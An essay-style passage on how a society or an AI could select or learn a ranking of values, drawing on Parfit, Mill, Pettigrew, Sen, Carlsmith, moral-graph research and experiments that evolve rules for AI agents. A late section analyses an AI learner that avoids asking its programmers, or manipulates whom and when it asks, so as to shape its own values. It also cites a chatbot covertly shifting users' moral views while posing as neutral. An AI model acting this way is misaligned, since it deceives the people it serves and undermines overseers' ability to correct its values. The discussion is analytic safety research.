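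Parfit's original story seems to favour the younger man. A young socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to do so if he later asks. He becomes conservative and does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because he regards the older man as, in an ethically important sense, a different person, who can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

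Many readers probably also sympathise with the peasants. Suppose a selfish young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give anything away, then becomes generous in old age. It is less obvious that she should hold him to his earlier wishes. If our verdict changes, we are judging the two sets of values, not just which came first.

### Judges who have lived both ways

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of the people who have experienced both clearly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they ought to. If these competent judges disagree, Mill would follow the majority. For moral codes, the judges would be people who have lived in both worlds. They would at least know what they were comparing, unlike the founders, who have lived in neither.

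But nobody can have a full childhood in both worlds. A woman who moves to the Contentment world at forty, after a childhood under Striving, brings a striver's tastes. She may find life there duller than people born there do. If she stays until she enjoys it as they do, she may no longer be able to enjoy the Striving world as she once did. The verdict could then depend on how many judges had moved in each direction.

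A defender of Mill can reply that migrants might still agree. If most people who moved in either direction ended up preferring the same world, their upbringings could hardly explain it, since those would have pulled them opposite ways. Their agreement would be evidence in that world's favor, and probably the best evidence experience could provide. It would be weaker evidence if that world were addictive, so that anyone who spent time there could no longer enjoy anything else.

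Mill noticed that some people who have known the higher pleasures give them up for lower ones, and argued that they had lost the capacity for the higher kind. But a supporter of Striving could say this about every migrant who settles happily in the Contentment world. A supporter of Contentment could reply that the migrants who left had never learned to enjoy peace and quiet. They can't agree on which judges are competent until they agree on which capacities matter, and that is a large part of their disagreement. Full information might not resolve it, since, as Bykvist argues, what fully informed people want still depends on their psychology.

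### Counting only the people who exist now

The founders could use their own scores. They have to make the decision, and their values needn't depend on whether anyone will share them later. In Bykvist's example, someone who wants to be honest in the future wants this whether or not he will still care about honesty then.

For some preferences, though, this gives absurd results. Pettigrew describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension now to receive a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but will probably hate it then, so he shouldn't go by his present tastes. Founders who chose their great-grandchildren's music by their own tastes would make the same mistake.

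A more serious objection is that the founders' scores also depend on the code they grew up under. If they had grown up under Contentment, they would have scored the worlds at 9 and 3 and chosen Contentment. Counting only present people therefore gives a society's previous code a lot of influence over the choice, even if that code was bad.

The founders may answer that they aren't ignoring later generations. They care whether their descendants will be happy, and the 5 they give the Contentment world already takes its inhabitants' satisfaction into account. Pettigrew considers a similar reply about individuals and rejects it. He separates what a person values now from the values she should use to make decisions, and asks how much those decision-making values should reflect what she values at other times. The founders face the same question, and someone who thought they should care more about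 their descendants' satisfaction would not accept 5 as the final score.

### Weighting past, present and future

Pettigrew's own proposal is to take a weighted average of what a person values at different times. He developed it for individuals, but we can try it on the founders. If they give their own scores a weight of $w$ and give the rest to the people raised under the chosen code, then

$$U(c) = w\,L_{\text{founders}}(f(c)) + (1-w)\,L_c(f(c))$$

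Contentment scores $5w + 9(1-w)$, or $9 - 4w$. Striving scores 7 whatever the weight, because the founders and the people raised under Striving both score its world at 7. So the founders should choose Striving if $w$ is more than one half, and Contentment if it is less.

One of Pettigrew's main examples has the same structure. Aneri is choosing between working in conservation, which suits her present values, and joining the police, where she would come to value conformity much more. She scores the police career 2 now but would score it 18 later, and she scores conservation 6 throughout. She should join the police only if she gives her future self's scores more than a quarter of the weight.

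The values of past selves can count as well. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and compares the case to a student who takes her dead grandmother's wishes into account because her grandmother made sacrifices for her education. A society might similarly give some weight to the values of the generations that built its schools and hospitals.

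Pettigrew raises what he calls the Stoic objection to requiring that a person's past, present and future selves count equally, even though equal weights seem the fairest choice. A woman might score life under an oppressive government at 2. She could protest, which would improve her society to one she would always score at 4. Or she could learn to approve of the government, and then score her unchanged life at 9. With equal weights, approving averages about 4.3 and protesting averages 4, so she should learn to approve. Pettigrew calls some results of this kind monstrous.

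He replies that she may give less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from her present ones. The more her future self would approve of oppression, the less that approval would count. In the three-group table, people raised under Contentment differ from the founders by 4 points on each world, while people raised under Striving differ by 1 point on one world and agree on the other. The founders could therefore give people raised under Contentment less than half the weight and choose Striving.

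This stops a future generation from deciding the result just by holding extreme views, but it also protects the views that people hold now. Slaveholders who expected their descendants to become abolitionists could discount those descendants' views for having changed so much. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. If we applied that rule to the slaveholders too, their values would get no weight, but we would need a master code to identify which values are impermissible.

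Pettigrew finds very few constraints on the weights, and says that those he accepts are closer to moral requirements than to requirements of rationality. He thinks philosophers can still help by describing considerations that people might want to reflect on when they set their weights. That is a reasonable answer for Aneri, who is deciding about her own life, but the founders are deciding for other people, who might set the weights differently. If people raised under Contentment gave more weight to values close to their own, they would give the founders' values less than half the weight and choose Contentment.

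## Learning the ranking from what people want to value

People have preferences about their own preferences. A woman who enjoys seeing a colleague fail may wish that she didn't, and the founders of a new society might reasonably give that wish more weight than her enjoyment. If such wishes could supply the outcome ranking, people would provide the standard themselves instead of having one imposed on them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope for something similar, because they want machines to act on human values that nobody knows how to write down.

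### Rankings of rankings

Economists often give each person a single preference ordering and use it to represent her interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected that one ordering can't represent all three. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his remark that someone who has no use for the distinctions between them "must be a bit of a fool".

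Sen gave each person several rankings and expressed that person's moral view as a ranking of those rankings. He applied this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Andy and Betty both inform because each cares only about their own prison sentence. But each may think it morally better to have preferences that give weight to the other's sentence. If both act as though they had those preferences, they stay silent and both do better. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) later formalised part of Sen's criticism while looking for a non-utilitarian way to assess welfare and deprivation.

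The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had described a similar idea in 1971, which he called second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Frankfurt thought that only people form such desires, although animals have desires and some even seem to deliberate. Sen's rankings of rankings and Frankfurt's second-order desires are both kinds of meta-preference.

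A person can use a meta-preference to choose between two ordinary rankings. Suppose Nora ranks the three worlds from the earlier example in two ways. When she thinks about the business she hopes to start, she puts the Liberty world first, the Welfare world second and the Equality world last. When she thinks about her poorest neighbours, she reverses the order. She would like to be someone who goes by the second ranking, so the Equality world comes first under her meta-preference.

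But Nora also wants her values to be her own, and she suspects that her concern for her neighbours is mostly guilt she learned from her parents. This meta-preference favours the business ranking and selects Liberty. She could ask which meta-preference she would rather follow, but she may have no answer, or two conflicting ones. Giving the meta-preferences equal weight doesn't help either, because the worlds tie at 2 points each under the Borda count used in the nine-voter example.

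Frankfurt later responded to such conflicts, as Scanlon describes it, by saying that a person has the will she wants when she identifies wholeheartedly with some of her higher-order attitudes and not others. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's interest had moved from the conditions for moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. Nora might well be happier if she stopped being torn, but she could do that by committing to either ranking.

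### Which choices count as mistakes

Anyone who wants to learn Nora's preferences has to infer them from what she does and says, some of which will be mistaken. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function $R$, which measures what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

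Suppose a man votes for Equality at every opportunity. He may want narrow gaps between rich and poor and be good at getting what he wants, or want wide gaps and be perfectly bad at getting them, or want nothing and vote from habit. All three explanations predict the same votes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything he does, so watching him for longer won't show which explanation is right.

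It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite therefore takes only two minus signs, which hardly lengthen the program. The explanation that the man wants wide gaps and always fails is about as simple as the explanation that he wants narrow gaps and succeeds.

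The explanation from habit may be simpler than either. A sensible account of a person has to specify how each of her biases works. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that attributes no wants to anyone can leave out these details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their case without proving it, and they admit that an explanation's length depends on the programming language used to write it. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, but she would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

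They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For example, nobody thinks that a beginner who loses at chess was trying to lose.

The assumptions are less widely shared where moral codes conflict. A libertarian may see a man's gambling as a choice that shows what he wants, while a supporter of Welfare sees a failure of self-control. The man may say he wants to stop, but an observer still has to decide whether he means it or is only trying to please his wife. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which the order of questions changed people's accounts of their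 own values. An observer who decides which choices are errors has therefore settled part of $R$ before learning begins.

### Extrapolating what people want

We could ask what people would want if they were wiser, instead of correcting their errors one at a time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This includes what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together (quoted in Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*). The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. Meta-preferences enter twice, because the extrapolated people are "more the people we wished we were" and the AI extrapolates as we would wish it to.

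For moral codes, $R$ would be the ranking that these improved people gave. This would avoid making a society's present prejudices permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that a machine much more intelligent than us would probably have truer beliefs on most topics, so we should leave as much of the reasoning to it as we can. This argument is strong for forecasts, but it applies to rankings only if some rankings are truer than others. Even then, the machine would need to have the goal of finding the true one.

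Stuart Armstrong doubts that we can hand over so much. He compares the usual ways of finding out what people value to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Temperature, wind speed and air pressure always change together there, so any of them can measure the weather. Similarly, what people say they want, what they choose and what they later regret mostly agree in everyday life. But a powerful AI could create situations as unfamiliar as a rainstorm would be in that town, and then we would need a theory of human values to decide which measure to trust.

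Armstrong's own approach starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their heads, such as thinking that an evening with friends would be better than working. A procedure would extend these comparisons to situations nobody has thought about, give them weights and combine them. Meta-preferences would raise or lower the weights.

Someone still has to decide how much a meta-preference can change the weights on a person's rankings. Suppose Nora's business ranking has a weight of 0.6 and her neighbour ranking 0.4. Using the same points as before, the Liberty world gets 1.2, the Welfare world 1 and the Equality world 0.8. If her wish to be generous can move 0.2 of the weight to the neighbour ranking, Liberty and Equality swap scores and Equality wins. If the same wish can move only 0.05, Liberty still wins.

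Defenders of extrapolation answer most worries of this kind by saying that wiser people would notice the problem and fix it. These people could, for instance, keep part of their group isolated and have the rest check it for signs of corruption. Armstrong replies that idealised people might notice a problem too late, after they had altered themselves. He also thinks we have more reason to trust our present values than those of people we can barely imagine.

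### Whether an idealised self has authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it. He finds the view attractive, and it has been something like his best guess about the nature of value. But he argues that no way of idealising a person has special authority.

His argument starts from the fact that people have a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings, with no separate list of values that an idealising process could protect while it improves everything else. The process is supposed to turn this tangle into coherent values. On the view he is discussing, the results are right because the process produced them, and there is no independent truth about value to check them against. We therefore need a reason to choose that process other than the rightness of its results.

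The most appealing process is to give people all the facts. Carlsmith imagines that a version of himself who knew everything might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and that this "galaxy Joe" might prefer patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines to a field of happy puppies. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe would have seen something precious or gone badly wrong. The result might also depend on the order in which he learned the facts. And if knowing some facts doesn't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them may not either.

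He makes the same point with a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether her ideal self has read the book. She may regard it as a kind of brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think it enlightened her.

We could let each person's actual preferences determine the process, but many people are as divided about it as Nora is. It is also unclear why a wish about our desires should outrank the desires themselves, since both are things we want. And if our present preferences about the process can't be wrong, we have no protection against bad ones. Some people would choose a process that shut out new information early and left them permanently deceived.

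If we instead ask which process our idealised selves would choose, we already need a process for idealising them. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the voting procedure that the best voting procedure would choose. We could look for a process that approves of itself, but that test is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could also make you grateful for it. The code about red hats on Tuesdays passed the self-endorsement test in much the same way.

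Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that almost any sensible way of reflecting might lead to the same values, which he allows is possible. The second is that we can tolerate some vagueness. Some men are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, and none of Carlsmith's plausible ideal selves devotes his life to eating bricks. The second reply seems a good answer for codes like Ruin, which every reasonable process would reject. It helps less with Liberty and Equality, because intelligent and well-informed people already disagree about how much freedom is worth.

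People who don't yet know what they value could also treat convergence as a bet. If the processes converge, they gain by following them, and if the processes don't, no answer was better than another and they have lost nothing. But a convinced egalitarian would lose a great deal if an arbitrary process turned her into a libertarian.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are advisers and that we have to choose which of them to follow. Some processes are still better than others. Nearly everyone would want to correct a man who is about to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, and correcting false forecasts about the three worlds is just as uncontroversial. Such corrections improve $f$, but choosing between advisers who agree on the facts requires a standard for $R$. Carlsmith can make that choice for himself, but a society has to make it for people who would choose differently.

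### What people say they would trust

People might agree on a process even if no process has special authority. Before the release of ChatGPT, researchers surveyed 1,000 people in the United States about how a powerful AI should get its instructions. They described three systems: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. For each system, they offered five sources for the instructions:

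- the wishes of the company that made the AI
- the preferences of a wide range of people
- the values of the AI's users
- what the users would do if they had a very long time to think
- whatever the AI believed would have the best outcome for society, after considering many possibilities

They asked both how people should design such a system and how far the respondents would trust it.

The company's wishes did very badly, especially on trust. The users' own values did well except when the AI was advising a government. Options that involved reflection generally did better than the others, and the instruction to seek the best outcome for society did best across the three systems.

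That instruction is the selection scheme with $R$ left unspecified. A libertarian and an egalitarian can both support it if each expects a wise machine to share their idea of what is best. The researchers give the example of religious people from different denominations who would be happy to let God decide, because each expects God to take their side. They had told respondents that the assistant was extremely wise and good at fulfilling its instructions, which removes many of the usual reasons for distrust. The survey is reasonable evidence that people dislike leaving the choice to companies, but weak evidence that they would accept the machine's answer if it went against them.

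### Asking people which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find out what people value without guessing from their behaviour or simulating wiser versions of them. They recruited 500 people representative of the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks the chatbot to describe the weapons the January 6 rioters used.

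A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which might refer to helping the girl find people with more life experience. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

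The language model GPT-4 then wrote short stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these and judged whether the character had become wiser. When a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They call one value wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other there. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. They hope people can make moral progress through such steps without agreeing on a final principle, which is an attractive reply to the regress argument. Nora doesn't need a complete theory of the good to see that she became a better friend when she stopped giving advice and started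 listening.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. However, people can accept a graph as a guide to a chatbot's advice without accepting it as a guide to how they are taxed. A libertarian and an egalitarian could agree that a chatbot should help a frightened girl think for herself and still disagree about taxes. The researchers also say they don't know how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures.

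The process relies on moral decisions that the participants didn't make. GPT-4 grouped the values that might be wiser versions of each other and wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this lets the model's biases in, and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A useful test would be to tell each story in both directions and see whether participants still preferred the same value.

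The method of picking winners matters too. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally developed for ranking web pages, in which a value gains more by beating a strong rival than a weak one. Suppose participants judge X wiser than three other values, and Y wiser than X. X has won three comparisons and Y only one. If each value starts with 1 point and passes a share $s$ of its score to the value that beat it, then

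$$X = 1 + 3s, \qquad Y = 1 + s(1 + 3s)$$

With $s = 0.85$, a common setting, Y wins by 4.02 to 3.55. With $s = 0.5$, X wins by 2.5 to 2.25. Y wins only if $s$ is more than two thirds.

PageRank can bring out expertise, which gives Klingefjord and colleagues a good reason to prefer it to counting votes. Participants who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed a value that the researchers call "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the count of direct votes. That is encouraging if those participants understood the question best, but someone who thought that religious leaders understood it best would see the result as a flaw.

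They left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases, and ignored the arrows in the graph's one small cycle. They expect more cycles in disputes where one side's gain is the other's loss, and suggest handling them by voting or by giving people separate AI models. Separate models might work for personal advice, but Liberty's and Equality's supporters must live under the same property laws, so they would again have to choose a voting rule.

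*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends this approach from AI systems to institutions. It recommends moral graphs over methods that record people's values as plain text, which may collect only labels such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life". It also suggests using graph algorithms to identify a group's wisest values. A larger graph would contain more people's moral experience, but it would still need a definition of wisdom and a setting for $s$.

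### Different principles that fit the same choices

Another approach is to collect people's choices and look for written principles that would explain them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (June 2026), Clifford, Amir and colleagues tested how well this works. They used pairs of chatbot answers, with a record of which answer people preferred. A language model proposed principles such as "choose the answer that shows understanding of the user's concern", and the researchers checked how well a list of these principles predicted choices that the model had not seen.

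Two models produced quite different lists from the same set of conversations. One list was more about relationships and understanding the user, while the other was more about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Yet the first list predicted 65.7% of the new choices correctly and the second 66.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. Both lists also got about a third of the choices wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect predictions can fit opposite accounts of what people want, so we have little reason to expect more accurate lists to look more alike.

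A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when the principles conflict. Suppose the most reliable principle favours answer A and two weaker ones favour answer B. A majority vote picks B, but following the most reliable principle gives A. With the principles fixed, Clifford and colleagues found that a language model given the whole list chose the same answer as a majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles for clarity raised this to 78%. Results for single principles also varied between models. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, they matched on which answer it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with about 80% for repeated runs of one model.

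The same could happen with a society's laws. A century of court decisions might fit "protect people from coercion" and "protect the weak" equally well, because weak people are coerced most often. The two principles could then support opposite conclusions about a new tax, and the old decisions wouldn't show which one the judges had been following.

### A learner that influences its own lessons

So far we have assumed that the learner only wants to find out what people value. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that a machine that acts while it learns already has some values, which may give it a reason to influence what it learns.

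His example is a machine that is evenly split between two views. Only baking cakes is good on one view, and only causing deaths is good on the other. The machine can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which view is correct. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is only 0.5.

If the two answers are equally likely, the machine should ask. Half the time it will then make one cake, and half the time it will cause three deaths. The cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3 by the values it will have after hearing the answer, so asking has an expected value of 2. But a badly designed machine might judge these later actions by its present, divided values. The cake would then count for 0.5 and the deaths for 1.5, so asking would be worth only 1 on average. Causing the deaths without asking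 would be worth 1.5, so the machine would not ask.

A better design avoids that error but can still go wrong. Suppose the machine has worked out that its programmers will say that cakes are good. If it asks them now, it will make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows the answer. If cakes were the easier option, it would even give up something else it valued to get the answer.

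Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every set of values $u$ and every action $a$, the machine must satisfy

$$E\big[P(u \text{ is correct} \mid a)\big] = P(u \text{ is correct})$$

If a machine can predict which way an answer will move its estimate, it should have moved the estimate already. For example, if it can predict that it will be told cakes are good, it should believe this now, and then it gains nothing by not asking.

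This rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the machine can make cakes or deaths, three of one or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It plans to make three of the easier one, which has an even chance of being good, so its expected score is 1.5. If a reliable person tells it that the good one is the harder one, its expected score falls to 1, so it would rather not be told. Yet the news doesn't break the rule, because cakes and deaths are still equally likely to be good. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact the machine might learn. He isn't sure how to build such a machine, or whether the stronger condition is too strict to be useful.

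He also offers a simpler design. When the machine changes from values $u$ to values $v$, its programmers adjust its score to cancel whatever it expected to gain or lose from the change. It then has no reason to seek the change or resist it. Before the change, however, the machine would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. The design also works only for changes the programmers have approved. Armstrong wants the machine to resist illegitimate attempts to change its values, so somebody has to decide which attempts are legitimate.

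A government that learned its outcome ranking from public opinion could have the same motive. If it found the Liberty world much easier to bring about than the Equality world, it might ask people about their values just after a tax scandal. Armstrong lists similar tricks a machine could use, such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, and asking leading questions.

Recent evidence suggests that such methods could work. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot talked to people for about five minutes about an event they had rated from 1 to 9. Researchers told it to present itself as a neutral coach while trying to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5, without revealing which way it was pushing. The conversations produced lasting changes. Because the researchers chose the direction, the study doesn't show that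 a machine would try this for its own purposes. But a learner with a stake in the answers could use the same kind of conversation to move people's values towards its own.

It would be impractical to forbid the learner to influence anyone, because a useful conversation about values often changes people's minds. The chatbot in the moral graph study asked people to consider the values behind their slogans, and many probably left with a different view of what mattered to them. Someone has to decide which of these changes count as reflection and which as manipulation, and it isn't safe to leave that decision to people whose values the learner has already changed.

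## An experiment that selected rules for AI agents by a score

Researchers can rerun a small simulated society under several sets of rules, which can't be done with a real one. They can then observe the outcomes instead of forecasting them, and keep the rules whose outcome ranks highest. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) carried out this whole selection scheme with AI agents in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their $R$ is a short formula, so we can change it and see whether the same rules are still selected.

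### The grid world

Six agents, all run by the same OpenAI language model, shared a grid of 36 squares. Three were building a shelter, which needed 150 units of wood. The other three were building a market, which needed 120 units of stone and 30 gems. Each agent could see only the squares around it. On each of 40 turns, it could take one action, such as moving, gathering a resource, depositing it, sending a message, giving something away, stealing or attacking. An attack had a 25% chance of eliminating its target.

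Every ten turns, a mechanism called the Overseer removed the agent that had deposited the least, so at most two of the six could survive. An agent could protect itself by depositing more or by making sure another agent deposited less.

Kumar and colleagues compared four sets of written rules, with all six agents following the same set. The first set was adversarial and told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. The second set followed principles from the AI company Anthropic and told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third set from a description of the game.

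The fourth set came from an evolutionary search that began with the adversarial rules. A language model revised a set of rules based on its score, productivity and rate of conflict. The search tested each revision in two simulations and mostly built on the versions that scored well. It kept three separate populations of rule sets so that one mediocre idea was less likely to dominate the search, and the populations exchanged their best members every five iterations. After 30 iterations, the researchers took the highest-scoring rules.

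### How the score ranks societies

Kumar and colleagues call their measure the Stability Score:

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

Productivity, $P$, is the average share of the two projects that the teams completed. Survival, $V$, is the share of agents alive at the end. Conflict, $C$, is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. A total below zero counts as zero, which stands for complete failure.

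They link each term to an ethical tradition. Productivity reflects the utilitarian aim of maximising total output, survival reflects Rawls's concern for the worst off, and the conflict penalty reflects the principle that people should not harm others. They also cite a result from welfare economics that any specific formula of this kind requires value judgements.

These connections are loose. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, and nobody in the grid world is better off for having a shelter. The weights also don't come from the traditions, and they have moral consequences. Under this formula, one attack or theft lowers the score by 0.02, as much as losing 4 percentage points of productivity. If the attack also leaves one fewer survivor, the score falls by another 0.05, so a killing improves the score if it raises productivity by more than 14 points. After the tenth attack or theft, further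 ones lower the score only if they reduce survival or productivity.

### The results

These are the averages over ten runs with each set of rules:

| Rules | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

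Survival adds 0.1 to each of the last three scores, because the Overseer left two survivors whatever the rules were. The survival term, which was meant to protect the worst off, therefore did not affect the choice among these three. It counted only against the adversarial rules, under which the agents killed one another.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) used a later version of the grid world in which the game lasted 80 turns. No agent survived under any set of rules, but the evolved rules still ranked first, with an average Stability Score of 0.458.

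The original productivity figures are hard to reconcile with the published description of the game. With one agent leaving every ten turns, the agents have 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total. If each can gather only one unit per turn, they can gather at most 180 units, which is too few to complete 91% of projects that need 300 units. The program may have counted resources differently from the description. The figures still show how the formula ranks the four sets of rules, but they are weaker evidence of how well such rules would work elsewhere.

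### Changing the weights

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights, moving each weight up or down by at most 0.1. The evolved rules always beat the helpful, harmless and honest rules, which always beat the adversarial ones. Any positive weights would have given the same order, because the helpful rules did better than the adversarial rules on all three measures and the evolved rules did at least as well as the helpful rules on all three.

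The test left out Claude's rules, whose place does depend on the weights. They led to 21 points more productivity than the helpful rules but 9 points more conflict. If $a$ is the weight on productivity and $c$ the weight on conflict, the helpful rules come out ahead when

$$0.09c > 0.21a, \quad \text{or} \quad c/a > 2.33$$

In the original score, conflict has only 0.4 times the weight of productivity. With weights of 0.2 for productivity, 0.3 for survival and 0.5 for conflict, the helpful rules would win by 0.160 to 0.157. A conflict rate of 9% means about one attack or theft per run, and people with different priorities could easily disagree about whether finishing another fifth of the building work is worth that.

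The evolved rules rank first under any positive weights on the three measures, because no other set beats them on any one. People who care only about these measures can accept that result without agreeing on how much each one matters relative to the others, just as supporters of the three codes could all reject Ruin.

### Adding communication to the score

The result is less secure if something else matters too. Under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, 62.2% of the agents' actions were social, which means that they sent messages or gave resources away. The figure was 54.7% under Claude's rules and 0.9% under the evolved ones. Suppose we add the share of social actions to the score with a weight of $k$:

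| Rules | Score with communication |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless, honest | $0.249 + 0.622k$ |
| Written by Claude | $0.332 + 0.547k$ |
| Evolved | $0.556 + 0.009k$ |

Claude's rules score higher than the evolved ones when $k$ is more than about 0.42, which is less than the weight on productivity. The helpful rules score higher than the evolved ones when $k$ is more than about 0.50, and highest overall when $k$ is more than about 1.11.

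It would be strange to value these particular messages so highly. In the examples that Kumar and colleagues give, agents mostly announce that they are heading north to look for wood, and each message uses up a turn. But people value conversation and generosity for their own sake, whereas under the original score, talking is only lost time. Many people would dislike a town where everyone hauled timber and hardly spoke, however quickly it built things.

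Even the advice to keep quiet may not apply to other games. Niranjani and colleagues ran a similar search on a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that grows and is shared equally, so each does best by letting the others contribute. The evolved rules for that game required every player to contribute and to broadcast a message every round. But in their new grid world, where agents could send a message and still act, the evolved rules continued to discourage most broadcasts.

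### What the search discovered

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative norms "can be discovered rather than prescribed", which is partly right. The top evolved rule requires agents to immediately deposit anything they are carrying that their team needs, and another sends agents towards whichever resource their team lacks most. Nobody gave the search these rules, and Claude's rules were vaguer. The evolved rules are discoveries about $f$, because they concern which instructions get things built in this world.

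The case for the cooperative norms is weaker. The score subtracted points for attacks and thefts, and the model that revised the rules received the conflict rate each time. Conflict disappeared in the first iteration, while the rule about depositing immediately didn't appear until the twenty-third. The evolved rule against aggression includes the justification "Minimizing conflict protects score."

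The Overseer also shaped the rules. The second evolved rule has each agent keep its deposits above those of its lowest-depositing teammate, so that the Overseer removes another agent instead. No set of rules could abolish the Overseer, so the search could not test whether the society would be better off without it.

The comparison with Claude was also uneven. According to the paper, Claude knew the objective, but the prompt printed there describes the game without giving the score, and Claude was told that there is no explicit winner. Claude had one attempt and hadn't seen the score it was judged by, while the search got feedback on that score after every revision.

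In a follow-up, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave two rival factions separate rules, removed the Overseer, and stopped counting attacks on the other faction as conflict because they considered them a legitimate tactic. In the grid world, when they selected one faction's rules by its own score, it learned to build and mostly left its rival alone. They got a real contest only when they selected rules by the faction's score minus its rival's. In the public goods game, when they selected both factions' rules by their own scores, both reached about 0.78. When they selected one faction's rules only for lowering the other's score, the other averaged about 0.2. The same kind of search can find peaceful or hostile norms, depending on which score the researchers choose to maximise.

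### Methods that ask for a ranking

*Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method that makes this dependence explicit. The user must rank a society's moral values before the selection begins. Each value is worth one point more than all the values below it combined, so three values would be worth 4, 2 and 1. The method then picks the compatible set of rules with the highest total value. Users can also give weight to what the rules cost and to how many of the proposed rules the set represents.

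The example is set at an airport border. One rule, which supports free movement, lets everyone cross. Four others, which support safety, require people to register passports or fill in forms. If free movement ranks above safety and nothing else counts, the method selects free crossing plus a form for either locals or visitors, because the example assumes these rules are compatible. If safety ranks above free movement, passport registration for everyone replaces free crossing.

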